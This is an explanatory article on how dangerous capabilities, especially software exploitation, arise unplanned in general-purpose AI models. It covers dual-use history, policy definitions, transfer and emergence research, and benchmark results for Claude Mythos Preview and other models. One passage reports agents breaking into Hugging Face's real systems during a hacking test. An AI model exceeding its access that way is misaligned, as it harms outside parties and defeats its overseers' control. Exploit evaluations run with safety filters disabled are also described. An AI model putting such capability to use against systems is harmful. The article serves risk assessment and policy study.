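# How Dangerous Capabilities Transfer Across Domains in General-Purpose AI Models

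## What dual use means for a general-purpose model

A general-purpose AI model learns from broad data, and people can use it for many tasks that its developer did not choose in advance. For example, a single language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can draft letters, translate, write computer programs and answer questions about chemistry. Some of these tasks border on hazardous domains, which are fields where skilled misuse could cause serious harm, such as computer attacks, biology or chemistry. Transfer happens when training for one kind of task also improves performance at another. An improvement that the developer did not design the training to produce is an unplanned capability. For example, a company that trains a model to write better software may find that the model has also become better at breaking into other people's software.

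A technology or skill has dual use if it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples from chemistry. The doctor who first synthesised nitroglycerine studied its power to lower blood pressure, and the same compound led Alfred Nobel to dynamite. Fritz Haber's synthesis of ammonia still matters to fertiliser production, and Haber later drove the weaponisation of chlorine and phosgene in the First World War. Haber's case is the closer parallel to a general-purpose model because mostly his skill as a chemist, rather than a single substance, carried over from fertiliser to gas warfare.

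### From export licences to laboratories and AI

Dual-use policy covered goods before it covered knowledge. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, calls an item dual-use if it has both civil applications and applications in terrorism, war or weapons of mass destruction. Computing came under such controls early. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) describe US export restrictions of the 1970s that kept high-performance computers from the Soviet Union, and a long dispute over encryption that ended in the 1990s with looser controls. Export licences suit goods that a firm ships across a border, but they are much less effective at controlling a published method.

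Events in the life sciences drew attention to that difficulty. In 2001 an Australian laboratory trying to develop a contraceptive vaccine for wild mice unexpectedly produced a mouse virus that was virulent even in immune animals. *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2015) lists this among the events that preceded a 2004 report by the US National Research Council, which introduced the phrase "dual use dilemma" for beneficial research whose results others could misuse. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos, 2014) interprets the report as shifting concern from technologies to research. A US advisory board on biosecurity then defined "dual-use research of concern" as life-science research whose results someone could foreseeably and "directly" misapply, with broad consequences for public health, agriculture,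 the environment or national security (definition reproduced in *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons*).

In 2011 two laboratories tested this definition when they submitted papers on an avian influenza virus they had made transmissible between mammals. The board at first advised the journals to publish the general finding and withhold the details needed to replicate the work. In March 2012 its members learned that redaction would trigger export-control rules and that sharing the details only with selected people was not feasible. They then recommended publishing both papers in full, unanimously for one and by a split vote for the other.

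Imperiale and Casadevall object that the term "dual use" on its own singles out very little, since a car can carry a bomb and a kitchen knife can kill. Marris and colleagues object that talk of dual use makes research sound easy to turn into a weapon, when laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice and teamwork and cannot get from an article. They point to weapons programmes in the United States, the Soviet Union and Iraq, where the need to align many specialised teams constrained progress. Both objections apply to AI. Calling a model dual-use is not very informative until someone measures its uplift, or how much better a person does at a task with the model than with the other means available.

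*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a 26-author report that grew out of an Oxford workshop, was an early and much fuller application of the idea to AI. It states that "artificial intelligence is dual-use in the same sense that human intelligence is". Intelligence serves both benign and harmful tasks, and many tasks worth automating are themselves dual-use, so researchers may be unable to avoid all work that others could use for harm. The report gives the example of a drone that delivers parcels, which need not differ much from one that delivers explosives.

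Most of the systems the 2018 paper considered did one thing each, such as recognising a face or imitating a voice. The paper described the techniques behind recent progress as "often quite general purpose", and predicted that AI systems would become competent at a wider range of security-relevant tasks. At that time, the generality lay mainly in these techniques, which developers applied afresh to each task, but trained models are now general-purpose themselves.

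### A tool, a narrow model and a general-purpose model

Computer security offers the clearest example of one tool with two kinds of user. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break a system's security rules. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to gain something forbidden, and a zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it. A fuzzer looks for vulnerabilities by feeding a program random inputs until the program crashes, since a crash often points to a flaw. The fuzzer works the same way for the program's maintainer, who repairs the flaw, and for an attacker, who tries to build an exploit on it.

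Brundage and colleagues built a scenario on this, as an illustration, not a forecast. Neural networks make fuzzers much better, and the well-defended systems of large companies and some government bodies become safer. A year or two later, criminals adopt the same methods. Up-to-date software mostly withstands the attacks, but older phones, laptops and household devices do not, and tens of millions of people each have to pay a ransom of 300 euros. Who is harmed depends largely on whose devices get security updates. The fuzzer's function stays the same throughout, though, and anyone can describe it in advance.

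The owner of a narrow model, one built for a single field, can make it pursue the opposite goal, which is not possible with a fuzzer. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) is the standard demonstration. Two of its four authors worked for Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small US company whose program MegaSyn proposes new molecules as candidate drugs. Other machine-learning models score each proposal, and the scores steer the search. The program normally rewards predicted activity against a disease target and penalises predicted toxicity. For a Swiss conference on the security implications of new science, the team changed it to reward predicted toxicity as well as activity, and directed the search towards compounds like the nerve agent VX.

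In less than six hours the program generated 40,000 molecules that scored within the chosen threshold. They included VX and other known chemical warfare agents, and the scoring models predicted that many of the new structures would be more toxic than the publicly known agents. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* mentions modest resources, including open-source data and a 2015 Mac. The researchers admitted that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us", despite earlier projects on Ebola and neurotoxins. They withheld details of the method, and Ekins, the company's chief executive, later said that the journal's editor and reviewers cut more.

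The MegaSyn experiment is strong evidence that a beneficial objective can be one small change away from a harmful one, but weak evidence of uplift to a would-be poisoner. Nobody synthesised or tested the molecules, as the review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* stresses, so the toxicity figures remain predictions. Brackmann and colleagues, one of whom was also an author of the experiment, add that chemists already know routes to the traditional agents, and that using these is easier than establishing new ones would be. Marris and colleagues' point about tacit knowledge applies here too, because making a substance takes much more than a list of structures. The experiment also stayed within one field, since MegaSyn designed molecules both before and after the change.

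A general-purpose model can work across many fields because of how developers train it. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. Each error leads to small adjustments in its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Prediction is the only task developers specify at this stage, but the model gets better at predicting the next line of a program, a proof or a repair manual if it learns something about how programs, proofs and repairs work. Developers then often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure rates the attempt, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. Programming and mathematics suit this method well because a computer can check many of the answers. Developers can also adapt the model to a particular job through fine-tuning, which is further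 training on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

The developer or a customer may also turn the model into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a web browser or a command line and letting it take many steps towards a goal with little human direction. An agent that repairs software uses skills that also apply to other tasks, such as reading unfamiliar code, forming a guess about what is wrong, testing the guess and trying again after a failure.

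Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, argues that general-purpose models are novel because they can easily be switched to another domain. He is concerned that states find it hard to tell a rival's civilian AI from its military AI when a customer support model can also be used for intelligence analysis. He notes that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could navigate a map and draw pictures in a typesetting language without being trained for either task. Khlaaf and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, arguing that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside the distribution of their training data. They say this is why AI companies fine-tune commercial models on military data before armies use them.

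The two positions differ less than they seem to. Pretraining data is so broad that it covers something of most fields, so a capability nobody planned can still have a basis in the data. A model may be trained on a great deal of text about a hazardous subject but be able to do little with it until training in another subject improves its reasoning or persistence. Whether that happens is an empirical question, which arose for software exploitation in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The possibility also makes misuse harder to foresee. The makers of MegaSyn could have found the danger by asking what their program would do with its objective reversed, but the developer of a general-purpose model has no comparably short list of questions to ask.

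### A legal definition and its revocation

US law briefly had a name for such models. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined a "dual-use foundation model". "Foundation model" is a near-synonym for general-purpose model, and the definition combined several conditions:

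| Condition in the order | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Training on broad data, generally with self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels, as in pretraining) | Method of training |
| At least tens of billions of parameters | Size |
| Applicability across a wide range of contexts | Breadth |
| High performance, present or easily added by modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety | Capability |

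The order introduced three examples of the capabilities it covered with "such as", so the list was not exhaustive. A model might substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyber operations by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically. Or it might permit evasion of human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its provider had added technical safeguards to stop users from exploiting the unsafe capabilities.

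A model had to meet every condition, so the definition excluded small models with a dangerous skill and huge models without one. It would also have excluded MegaSyn, which was too narrow. The NTIA, a US government agency that adopted the order's term in its own report, acknowledged that AI researchers commonly use "foundation model" without implying a minimum size, and that not all such models display dual-use capabilities.

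The size condition was easier to check than the capability condition, which requires testing, but it was harder to justify. For its reporting duties, the order also set a threshold for the computing power used in training, at 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Khlaaf and colleagues objected that computing power is a poor proxy for capability, since developers had built equally capable copies of large models with far less of it. They added that almost no model of the time reached the threshold. These objections apply to using size as a measure of danger, but not to the capability condition.

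President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). His own Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), dropped size as a criterion. It directs the National Security Agency to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models" using classified tests of advanced cyber capability. Developers may then give the government early access, but none of the order's provisions may be read as authorizing compulsory licensing. Capabilities in biology, chemistry and the evasion of control do not count towards the designation. Such a threshold would cover a model with dangerous biological skill only if its cyber skill had also risen.

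### Capability, tendency and use

The revoked order's provision on safeguards rests on a distinction between capability, tendency and use, which ordinary talk of "dangerous AI" tends to blur. A capability is something a competent person can get a model to do. Better tools, more attempts or some fine-tuning may bring out a capability that a quick trial misses, and the order allowed for this by including models that someone could easily modify. A tendency is what a model does without being asked, and use is what people do with it.

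Tendency is the least familiar of these as a security concern, because a fuzzer or a drug-design program has no opportunity to pursue a goal by means its operator never chose, while an agent has many. The evaluation organisation METR reported in its *Brief independent investigation* of August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a test of hacking skill that July. Brundage and colleagues had limited their report to people who set out to do harm, and left unintended harm to a separate literature on AI safety. That separation is harder to maintain with agents, because the skill that makes an agent useful to an intruder also determines how much damage it can do unprompted.

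A model's capabilities do not determine how people use them. Marris and colleagues cite work on weapons control which found that people can often tell defensive from offensive knowledge only in a wider context. For example, a request to find the flaw in a piece of code reads the same whether it comes from the maintainer or an intruder. Safeguards, or measures that limit harmful use, have to work with whatever context is available. They may include refusals, filters on requests and restricted access to the model. Each of these can reduce misuse without changing the underlying capability, so neither a model's refusal to help nor the absence of known attacks is good evidence that the model lacks the skill.

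Developers who want to act before misuse appears therefore need a trigger based on capability. Several companies' safety frameworks include capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or restrict a model. The developer has to name each capability in advance, which is fairly simple for a skill it is trying to train but much harder for one that arises as a by-product.

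## The argument that dangerous capabilities transfer unplanned

Developers can prepare for a dangerous by-product only if they have some reason to expect one. The general reason is an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Training for useful work improves broad skills such as coding, reasoning and persistence.
2. Harmful tasks in different domains draw largely on those skills.
3. The remaining domain knowledge is in the model's training data, or the model can look it up.
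4. People can obtain what is still missing, such as equipment, access or hands-on skill.

Therefore, better general training makes harmful tasks easier in domains that nobody aimed at.

The conclusion is only that the tasks become easier, and they may still be hard. The premises are also matters of degree, and may hold well for software but poorly for biology.

### Do skills carry over?

One objection is that training may improve only the skills it rewards. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this for reinforcement learning by comparing 18 openly available models with the models their developers had started from, using 16 sets of test problems in mathematics, code and knowledge-heavy fields such as law, finance and medicine. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points in the domains the developers had trained on and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere. Results outside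 the training domains varied widely. Six of the 18 models improved there, one of them by 24 points, while another model lost 28 points.

Transfer depended on which domains were involved. Models trained only on mathematics gained 2.2 points in mathematics and 4.8 in code, and models trained only on code gained 9.5 points in code and 15.4 in mathematics. But scores on knowledge-heavy tests fell by 0.3 points after training on either or both. Hu and colleagues then trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain. Training on mathematics again improved performance in code, while training on either subject lowered scores on knowledge-heavy tests. Their explanation is that mathematics and code share a structure of exact logical steps, whereas legal or medical questions require interpretation and broader knowledge.

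Other experiments also found uneven transfer. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), performance in mathematics, code and science improved with training in other domains, while performance in logic, simulation and tasks with tables improved mainly with training on those tasks themselves. The paper attributes this difference to pretraining, which had already given the model deep knowledge of mathematics, code and science that reinforcement learning could bring out even with problems from other domains. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) found that training on mathematics alone improved general reasoning and code in two small models. Transfer between closely related tasks is more dependable. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports gains within every category of reasoning problem it tested, from 6.3% in arithmetic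 to 11.7% in algebra.

These results support the argument for software, because exploiting a program takes the kind of exact, checkable reasoning that transferred well. They count against it for fields that depend on judgement and specialised knowledge. A defender of the argument can reply that the models in *Breaking Barriers* had at most 32 billion parameters, and that training on many subjects at once may produce broader skills. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning* offers some support for the second point, since an even mixture of six domains improved general reasoning with little interference between them. But size alone may not help, since Hu and colleagues found that larger versions of the same models gained more within their training domains than outside them.

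Most of these tests also use short problems with checkable answers, so they provide little evidence about persistence or tool use. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) examines agents that could run code but were trained only on mathematics. Its method includes a standard tool interface and prompt format to encourage transfer, which would be unnecessary if tool skills always transferred on their own.

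### Do harmful tasks need the same skills?

*What is the AGI in Offensive Security?* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that language models can in principle learn to hack, because hacking consists of manipulating symbols. It treats the inputs a computer system accepts as a language, and a vulnerability as a dangerous region of that language. The attacker in effect programs the system by choosing inputs that make it do something its makers never intended.

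The result depends on the paper's explicit assumption that the environment is digital, discrete and computable. It also doesn't show that exploiting software is easy, since proving theorems is symbol manipulation too, and some theorems took centuries to prove. The paper therefore does not claim that current models can carry out attacks alone. Its argument makes transfer into software exploitation plausible, but only tests can measure how much transfer has happened.

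Outside software, moving a capability between domains may take much more work, even when the domains require many of the same skills. Hickey stresses how easily general-purpose models switch domains, but he also lists requirements for converting a civilian capability into a military one, including further research, suitable hardware, testing in the new setting and compatibility with existing systems. He counts unintended conversions as well as deliberate ones. A model that is good at planning deliveries may therefore have most of the reasoning needed for military logistics and still be of little use to an army until those requirements are met.

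### Missing knowledge and missing means

Some of the knowledge a harmful task needs may be secret, such as a program's private source code or a classified weapon design. Evidence from cyber operations weakens the usual reply that a capable agent can work out some of this knowledge itself, for example by reverse engineering, which means studying a finished program to reconstruct how it works. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for AI, reports that AI performance in these operations fell sharply in phases for which the AI had little training data, such as reverse engineering. Performance also fell when the work required managing several processes at once.

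Tacit knowledge poses a different problem. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that experts averaged 48% on the institute's written chemistry questions and 38% on its biology questions. Leading models had far surpassed the experts in biology, and chemistry was catching up. Yet the institute calls knowledge alone "far from sufficient" to match the laboratory support a PhD researcher can give. It therefore also tests whether models can write laboratory protocols and diagnose failed experiments, and reports considerable progress on both.

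Unlike an article, a model can answer questions about what went wrong on a particular day, so it can supply some of the guidance a beginner would otherwise get from a colleague. But the beginner first has to notice the relevant detail and describe it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had ample money but failed to make biological weapons, partly because its members did not understand the organisms they were growing. Its failure is evidence that a lack of expertise can be a barrier, which is also a reason to worry about a tool that supplies expertise. Written tests cannot establish how much a model would help such a group, so researchers have also run a laboratory trial with novices.

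Physical means are the hardest to supply, because a model cannot provide a laboratory, restricted materials or access to a locked building. Many attacks on software need only a computer and a network connection, though an attack on a wireless network also needs radio equipment within range. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which advice cannot replace. The premise that people can obtain what is missing therefore depends mainly on the people and supplies involved, and in some domains it is false for nearly everyone.

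How much a model helps also depends on who is using it. A state weapons programme may already have equipment and specialists, so a model's advice adds less. A lone beginner may learn a great deal from the model but have nowhere to use that knowledge. On this argument, uplift should be largest for people who have the means, or can easily get them, and mainly lack the skill.

### An illustrative calculation

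One missing element can matter more than several partial improvements, because a task fails if any necessary step fails. Suppose a hypothetical task has ten necessary steps, each of which succeeds independently with probability *p*. The whole task then succeeds with probability *p*¹⁰, which is 10.7% when *p* is 80% and 59.9% when *p* is 95%.

Now suppose one of the ten steps is physical, the model cannot help with it, and its chance of success stays at 10%. The same improvement in the other nine steps then raises overall success only from 1.3% to 6.3%.

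| Success at each step the model helps with | All ten steps improve | Nine improve, one stays at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 80% | 10.7% | 1.3% |
| 95% | 59.9% | 6.3% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% |

The physical step is a bottleneck because it limits success on the whole task however well the other steps go. When the other nine steps each succeed 95% of the time, making them perfect would raise overall success from 6.3% to 10%. Doubling the physical step's success rate from 10% to 20% would instead raise overall success to 12.6%. An evaluator who tests only the nine steps that suit a model could therefore record excellent scores but learn little about whether people can complete the task.

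The model can still be dangerous despite a bottleneck. More than 93 attempts in 100 fail, but success is nearly five times as likely as before. That increase matters if many people try, or if one success would do very great harm.

If someone makes ten independent attempts, each with a 6.3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.063)¹⁰, or about 48%. This assumes that the 10% step can turn out differently on each attempt, as with a delicate procedure that sometimes works. Retries don't help if the obstacle is permanent, such as missing equipment. If the 10% means that one person in ten owns the necessary machine, retries can bring the owners close to certain success, but everyone else still has no chance, so the success rate across the group cannot exceed 10%.

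An agent can also retry a single step if it can tell that the step has failed. One independent retry raises a step's chance of success from 80% to 96%, which raises the chance that ten such steps all succeed from 10.7% to 66%. Persistence can therefore make an agent much more capable without any new knowledge. Retrying works best in software, where a failed attempt often uses few resources and the computer quickly shows whether something worked. In a laboratory, a failure may use up scarce material and leave no clue about its cause.

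Real steps are rarely independent, and an early misunderstanding can spoil every later step. The arithmetic still helps to interpret tests. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports "continued improvement" on separate hacking puzzles and "significant improvement" on simulated attacks with many steps. Compounding gains on individual steps would produce that pattern, but so would a specific improvement in planning.

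### The dispute over emergent abilities

The same arithmetic is part of a dispute about whether new abilities appear suddenly as models get larger. The dispute began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), in which Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They plotted test scores against scale, measured mainly by the computing power used in training. On some tasks, scores stayed near random guessing over a wide range of scale and then rose well above it. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the increase.

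Three-digit addition is a standard example. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) cite scores of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for 13 billion and 80% for 175 billion. In another test, models had to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model in 2020, did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be responsible. Wei and colleagues point out that Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters, without the major design changes the GPT-3 team had proposed.

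*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the researcher's choice of metric could explain both the sharpness and the unpredictability of the reported jumps. An exact-match test gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. Suppose, for simplicity, that an addition problem has a three-digit answer and that the model gets each digit right independently. Exact scores of 1%, 8% and 80% then correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% per digit, which is a much more even climb. According to Quanta Magazine, the team found in its own work that models predicted increasingly correct sequences of digits as they grew.

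Any pass mark can have this effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) expresses the reported ability as *A* = P(*Z* > τ), where *Z* is an underlying continuous score and τ is the pass mark. The score can rise smoothly with scale while the share of passes jumps, because many results cross the mark at about the same time. Before researchers call an ability emergent, the paper recommends that they use a continuous score where possible, vary the prompts, and look for measures inside the model that change before the visible jump.

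Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could make small, compounding improvements look like emergence. On six of their tasks, the probability that models gave to the correct answer improved at scales where the ordinary score did not. But they considered this explanation incomplete, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where a model chooses an answer from a fixed set. They also could not use these probabilities to predict the scale at which the ordinary score would start to rise.

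Later work has not settled the dispute. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rather than by size. Scores on two collections of multiple-choice exams began to improve only after the loss fell below a certain threshold. The threshold remained under two continuous metrics, including the probability the model gave to the correct choice. This is strong evidence against the claim that the choice of metric explains every jump, although it covers only exam questions.

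Some thresholds also follow from a model's design. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies a retrieval problem that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, cannot solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers. This limit holds whatever metric is used, so real thresholds can exist, but the example gives no reason to think that a particular dangerous skill has one. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in the vocabulary of small models during training. Ordinary loss curves stayed smooth and hid these changes, the reverse of the error that Schaeffer and colleagues had identified.

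The choice of metric seems to explain many reported jumps, but not all. The mirage argument is less reassuring for hazardous tasks, because the pass mark is often set by the task itself, not just by the researcher. An exploit, for example, either gives an attacker access or does not. A smoother measure may give earlier warning that models are approaching the pass mark, but it does not reduce the consequences of crossing it.

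### Sudden and unplanned capabilities

The word "emergent" has also caused confusion. Krakauer and colleagues found that some AI researchers use it for abrupt jumps in test scores, and others for abilities that a model's developers did not explicitly train. They would reserve it for cases in which a network forms new, simplified internal representations that help it perform well, and they do not require the change to be abrupt.

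Whether a capability appears suddenly is separate from whether anyone planned it. A company might deliberately train a model on arithmetic for months, give credit only for perfect answers, and see no progress until a late jump. A capability can also improve steadily even though nobody designed the training to produce it. The four-premise argument depends only on this second possibility, so Schaeffer and colleagues could be right about every reported jump without refuting it.

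Cyber capability shows that a capability can be unplanned and still partly foreseeable. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes that model's exploit skills to general improvements, not explicit training. Yet evaluators could see cyber capability rising well before Anthropic announced the model in April 2026. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports its February 2026 estimate that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The trend gave only partial warning, because Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded it. The institute could not tell whether the two models marked the start of a faster trend.

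A steady rise can also look sudden to people who see only the finished models. In the illustrative calculation, a developer might release one model at 80% per step and the next at 95%. Users would see success on the whole task go from about one attempt in ten to six in ten, even if the skill had grown smoothly during the training in between. More frequent tests with finer scores can reveal such a rise, but only in domains that someone has thought to test, so an unplanned capability may grow slowly for months without being measured.

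## Software exploitation as an unplanned result of training

Claude Mythos Preview's skill at hacking is a prominent candidate for a dangerous capability that arose as a by-product of training. Because of this skill, Anthropic gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers when it announced the model on 7 April 2026. In a technical post published the same day, Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic wrote, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attributed the capabilities to "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", which had also made the model better at repairing vulnerabilities.

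If that is right, Mythos Preview is a real example of the four-premise argument, provided that the gain was large and came from training aimed at something else. Outsiders have been able to check the size of the gain much better than its origin.

### Anthropic's own tests

One test measured whether a model could exploit flaws that were already known. Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 had found vulnerabilities in the part of the Firefox 147 browser that runs JavaScript. Anthropic then had it try to turn them into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same test. In 29 more attempts it achieved register control, a partial success in which the attacker can set values the processor is using.

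The figure of 181 counts successful attempts, not distinct vulnerabilities. The test left out Firefox's sandbox, which isolates a hijacked web page from the rest of the computer, so none of these exploits would have taken over an ordinary user's machine. The comparison between the two models is still informative because both faced the same flaws with the same defences missing.

In another test, the models also had to find the flaws. Anthropic ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points (places where a program accepts input) in about a thousand open-source projects. It graded the worst crash from each run on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash (tier 1) to complete control over what the program does next (tier 5). Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, each reached tier 1 between 150 and 175 times and tier 2 about 100 times, but tier 3 only once. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s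 new AI model finds and exploits zero-days* (2026) wrongly puts that single tier 3 result at tier 5. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5, all against fully patched software.

Crashes at the two lowest tiers slightly more than doubled, while complete takeovers went from none to ten. Compounding across steps would produce this pattern, since a takeover requires many more steps to go right than a crash does. Ten takeovers in 7,000 runs is only about one in 700, but the runs are automatic and someone who wants a single exploit can ignore the failures. A separate search of the OpenBSD operating system cost under $20,000 for a thousand runs and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines remotely.

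The most complete public demonstration concerned FreeBSD, another operating system. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to find vulnerabilities and write exploits for them. After searching hundreds of files over several hours, it found a 17-year-old flaw in the code that shares files over a network. The exploit it wrote gave an attacker without an account complete control of an affected server. No human helped after the initial request, whereas an independent company had needed to guide Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw. However, the target was unusually easy to exploit because two defences that normally hinder this kind of attack, a check for overwritten memory and random placement of the system's code, did not protect the vulnerable part.

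Mythos Preview did worse against stronger defences. It found many flaws in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system, including many that an attacker could trigger remotely, but several thousand scans produced no working remote exploit. The model succeeded only when it started with an ordinary account on the machine, which is easier. In nearly a dozen cases, it combined two to four vulnerabilities to gain full control from such an account. It also found a memory flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the program that keeps customers' systems apart when they share a cloud provider's hardware, but it could not build a working escape from a virtual machine.

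The post also mentions flaws in firmware and cryptography libraries and success at reverse engineering. Few outsiders could check the post's claims in April, because more than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched and Anthropic withheld the details. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some of the withheld documents, which readers can later use to confirm that the company had the documents in April, though not that their contents are correct.

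### ExploitGym and successive Claude models

Academic researchers soon provided a broader comparison. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) collected 898 vulnerabilities from real software, with 520 from userspace programs (ordinary applications and libraries), 185 from V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and 193 from the Linux kernel. An AI agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to build an exploit that runs code without permission and retrieves a secret string. A second AI agent reads the record of the attempt to judge whether the exploit used the intended flaw.

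In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues turned off the standard defences in the target software and arranged with the AI companies to disable the filters that normally block requests to exploit software. They then repeated the tasks the models had completed, with the software's defences turned on.

| Model | Successes, defences off | Userspace | V8 | Linux kernel | Successes, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
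| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 107 | 38 | 12 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The tenfold difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview supports Anthropic's own results on Firefox. Standard defences stopped most of the exploits, but 45 of Mythos Preview's 157 still worked. In 69 further cases, the model captured the secret string by using a different flaw from the one it had been given, usually a more powerful one it had found nearby while studying the first.

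Persistence seems to account for part of the gap. When given six hours per task instead of two, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after the second hour. Opus 4.7, although newer than Opus 4.6, solved fewer tasks and spent an average of 14 minutes on each, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. Records of its attempts show that it often stopped early after deciding a flaw could not be exploited. General progress from one model to the next therefore does not guarantee a higher exploit score, and a low score may reflect a tendency to give up as well as a lack of skill.

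The comparison isn't fully independent, because Anthropic ran the tests of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Those tests used only one judge, a Claude model, while most other results had two. The Claude judge was right in 56 of 58 cases checked against human experts, so the use of a single judge is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap. The prompts may also have differed between models. Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview had an additional file of prompts, but Anthropic's summary in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the prompts as identical for all models.

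That summary, which Carlini also co-wrote, compares successive Claude models on a finer scale. ExploitBench, a test built by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, uses 41 vulnerabilities in V8 with the engine's internal sandbox switched on. It gives credit for 16 separate capabilities on the way to a full exploit. All the models could trigger the flaws, but only those from Opus 4.6 onwards made progress towards an exploit inside the sandbox, and only Mythos Preview could reliably escape it. Mythos Preview ran its own code in 21 of the 41 cases. No other model did so under the same conditions, although one did it twice with a company's private tools.

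Claude models had therefore been passing intermediate stages before one of them could complete the task. Other measures also rose earlier. The Decoder's *Reasoning models like Claude Sonnet 4.5 are getting better* reports that Sonnet 4 found new vulnerabilities about 2% of the time in one test and Sonnet 4.5 about 5%. *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, March 2026) reports that Claude's success rate had doubled within six months on one security benchmark and within four months on another. All-or-nothing scoring often hides such progress, and much of it did not show in Opus 4.6's near-zero exploit scores.

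### How large the jump was

Some sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities, and pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched the model on several tests but caused no catastrophe on its release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and assessed vulnerability discovery and exploit development separately. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval, 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

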